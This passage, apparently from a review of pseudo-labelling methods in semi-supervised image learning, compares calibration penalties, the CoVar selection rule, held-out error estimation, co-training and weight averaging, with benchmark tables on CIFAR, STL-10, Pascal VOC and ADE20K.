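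penalty = Σ max(0, top score − score of class k − m)

The sum runs over all classes, and m is a margin that the engineer chooses. With a margin of 6 and scores of 10, 3 and 2, the gaps are 7 and 8, so the penalty is 1 + 2 = 3. The penalty is zero when no gap exceeds the margin. If every other class trails the top score by 6, the confidence is 97.8% for ten classes but only 80.3% for 100 classes, so the same margin can be stricter on a dataset with more classes.

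With the penalty, the ECE fell in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels, and the error rate fell in 16. The tests used pretrained vision transformers, and the results are averages over three runs. The table shows two of the improvements and both cases where the error rate did not fall.

| Method, dataset and labels | Error rate | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100, 200 | 31.28% → 27.57% | 27.77 → 21.56 |
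| FreeMatch, STL-10, 40 | 14.88% → 13.18% | 10.49 → 3.74 |
| FlexMatch, CIFAR-100, 400 | 17.61% → 18.15% | 11.95 → 11.61 |
| FixMatch, STL-10, 40 | 16.13% → 17.55% | 10.27 → 7.83 |

This is clearer evidence than the UDA result, because the penalty is the only change. It also shows that larger improvements in calibration don't reliably bring larger gains in accuracy. FreeMatch on STL-10 had the largest fall in ECE, but its error rate fell by only 1.7 points. Several of the differences in error, including the rise for FixMatch on STL-10, are smaller than the variation between runs.

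MixMatch, another method in their comparison, averages predictions and uses mixup. It was surprisingly well calibrated, but its error rate was typically 10 to 24 points higher than that of the methods with the penalty. A well-calibrated classifier can therefore still produce poor pseudo-labels.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the Bayesian layer with FixMatch on CIFAR-100. With 200 labels, it lowered the error from 31.3% to 28.5% and the ECE from 27.8 to 25.0 points. With 400 labels, it left the error almost unchanged (19.4% and 19.3%) and raised the ECE from 13.5 to 16.8 points. The penalty did better on both measures in both settings. However, Loh and colleagues trained a different kind of network from scratch, so this comparison does not show which method would do better on their network.

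### Looking beyond the top class

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, argue that confidence alone is not enough to select pseudo-labels, because two predictions with the same confidence can differ in how they divide the remaining probability. Their method also measures the variance v of the probabilities of all classes except the top one. If p is the confidence and K the number of classes, a prediction is more reliable by their criterion when the following sum is low:

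−log p + (K − 1)² × v / (2 × (1 − p))

Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier makes predictions for two images, each with 91% confidence. The first prediction gives each of the other nine classes 1%, so v is 0 and the sum is 0.09. The second gives the remaining 9% to one rival class, so v is 0.0008 and the sum is 0.45. The second prediction ranks as low as one with 64% confidence and no leading rival.

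The formula approximates the cross-entropy between the prediction and an ideal label, which has the same top class and spreads the remaining probability evenly. It therefore measures how far a prediction is from that ideal, not whether its top class is right. A high probability for a second class may be a warning sign, but it may also reflect a real similarity between classes. For example, a good network might assign 9% to "dog" for many cats it recognises correctly. Experiments are needed to tell whether the criterion finds more errors than confidence does.

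The method uses the two parts of the sum to divide the predictions into reliable and unreliable groups, then gives each prediction a training weight. Liu and colleagues added it to SimPLE, an existing semi-supervised method. On CIFAR-100, the error rate fell from 50.6% to 47.5% with 4 labelled images per class, and from 35.4% to 32.4% with 25. On STL-10, it fell from 41.6% to 22.1% with 4 labelled images per class.

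They also compared the selected pseudo-labels with those from a fixed threshold in image segmentation. Later in training, the fixed threshold accepted more pixels, but their labels became less accurate. The new method accepted more pixels than the threshold while keeping accuracy stable. This supports the selection rule as a whole but does not show that the network's probabilities became better calibrated.

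### Why errors seem to vanish on training data

Some methods adjust the threshold during training according to the estimated error rate of the pseudo-labels. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) shows why this estimate must come from images outside the training set. The network can memorise its labelled training images, so its error rate on them falls towards zero even if its predictions on unlabelled images stay wrong. A rule that loosens the threshold when the estimated error falls will then accept more and more wrong labels. The network learns from these labels, and the estimate does not reflect the resulting errors.

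Tarubinga measured the difference on ADE20K, a segmentation dataset of scenes with 150 classes. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95, 98.4% were right on the training images but only 89.3% on images the network had not trained on. The error rate estimated from the training images was therefore 1.6% instead of 10.7%.

The proposed remedy is to set aside 5% of the labelled images and measure accuracy on them after every pass. If at least 95% of the confident predictions are right, the method keeps a strict threshold of 0.95. Otherwise it switches to a rule that adapts to the network's average confidence. Tarubinga compared the two rules for six trained networks on three datasets. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100.

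| Dataset and network size | Confident predictions that were right | Adaptive rule's score minus strict rule's |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, base | 98.5% | −5.08 |
| Pascal VOC, small | 98.4% | −4.52 |
| Cityscapes, base | 98.4% | −0.49 |
| Cityscapes, small | 98.1% | −0.35 |
| ADE20K, base | 89.3% | +1.48 |
| ADE20K, small | 89.2% | +0.67 |

The 95% limit leads to the better rule in all six cases, but so would any limit between 89.3% and 98.1%. Tarubinga tested the 95% limit after training, on validation images. The ADE20K results come from single runs, and the strict version also used a different training loss. In practice the measurement would be less precise, because 5% of the labelled images in the Pascal VOC experiments is only about nine images.

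The held-out measurement is useful as a diagnostic, because the engineer can use it to choose a selection rule. It does not improve the network by itself. In a smaller test on Pascal VOC, adding it changed the score from 78.8 to 78.3.

The Pascal VOC network also shows that a low ECE can be a poor guide to how well selecting labels by confidence excludes errors. Its ECE was 0.007 because 98% of pixels had a confidence of at least 0.95 and nearly all of those predictions were right. But it was badly overconfident on the remaining 2%, which contained more than a third of its errors. A threshold of 0.95 admitted 63% of the errors, and an adaptive threshold near 0.33 admitted 99.9%.

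Accuracy peaked early under the adaptive rules. With a separate adaptive threshold for each class, it reached 84.1 after 4 passes and fell to 77.9 by the end of training. With the strict threshold, it peaked at 87.4 after 42 passes. These figures come from single runs. Over three runs, the best scores averaged 83.8 with the adaptive thresholds and 86.2 with the strict one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

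### When to stop and how to limit the damage

The most direct check is to have people verify a fresh random sample of accepted labels after each round. The sample must be new each time, because the network may have memorised images from earlier samples, and thresholds chosen on those samples will look better on them than on other images.

Checking newly accepted labels separately also helps. In the two-round illustration, the accuracy of all accepted labels fell from 85% to 82%. With 200 checks per round, the standard error of that difference is almost 4 points, so the engineer would probably miss the drop. But only 75% of the 2,000 new labels were right. Comparing 200 of them with 200 from the first round would show a gap of 10 points, with a standard error of about 4. The engineer should stop once the new predictions are no longer clearly better than the labels they replace.

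Two other reasons to stop are rising confidence with falling accuracy on held-out images, and a sudden jump in the share of accepted predictions. Under one of Tarubinga's adaptive rules, this share rose from 57% to 99% within eight passes. A high share does not prove failure, though, since the strict threshold also ended up accepting 98.9% of pixels.

A second model can catch some of the errors that one model would repeat. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Multi-Head Co-Training* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2021) attaches three classifiers to one shared network. Each classifier trains on a pseudo-label only if the other two agree on it, so it never learns directly from its own prediction. The three also receive different strongly augmented copies of each image, which keeps them from becoming too similar.

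On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the three classifiers combined had an error rate of 3.84%. Three separately trained networks that each learned from their own predictions had a combined error rate of 4.23%. When all three classifiers saw the same strong copy, the error rate was 4.03%. As with cross-validation, agreement does not protect against consistent labelling errors that all the classifiers learn.

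More accurate pseudo-labels do not always produce a better classifier. In one of their tests, pseudo-labels made from the original images were more accurate than those made from the weak copies, but the final error rose from 3.84% to 4.55%.

Chen and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to a trained FixMatch network on CIFAR-100, which cut its ECE from 15.6 to 5.3 points. They did this only after training, so it could not affect the pseudo-labels.

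Averaging a network's weights over time is another common safeguard, with mixed results. Loh and colleagues tried it with PAWS, a method that labels images by their similarity to labelled ones and accepts every pseudo-label. Averaging raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, but only from 74.4% to 74.5% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels. They also tried FixMatch with a form of averaging that gives recent weights more influence. This raised accuracy from 56.4% to 56.8% with 400 labels and lowered it from 74.2% to 74.0% with 4,000.

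Averaging also cannot stop a prolonged decline. In Tarubinga's run with separate thresholds for each class, an averaged copy of the network produced the pseudo-labels. The copy's score fell 6.1 points from its peak, about as much as the network's (6.0 points).

The engineer can also restart the network from its initial weights before each round. The restarted network has not yet memorised the previous pseudo-labels, so it may correct an isolated error if similar images have the right labels. But it will learn any consistent pattern of errors again. Restarting is therefore safer if the engineer also restores the original observed labels and keeps a replacement only when the new network, or a second one, supports it without having trained on that image.
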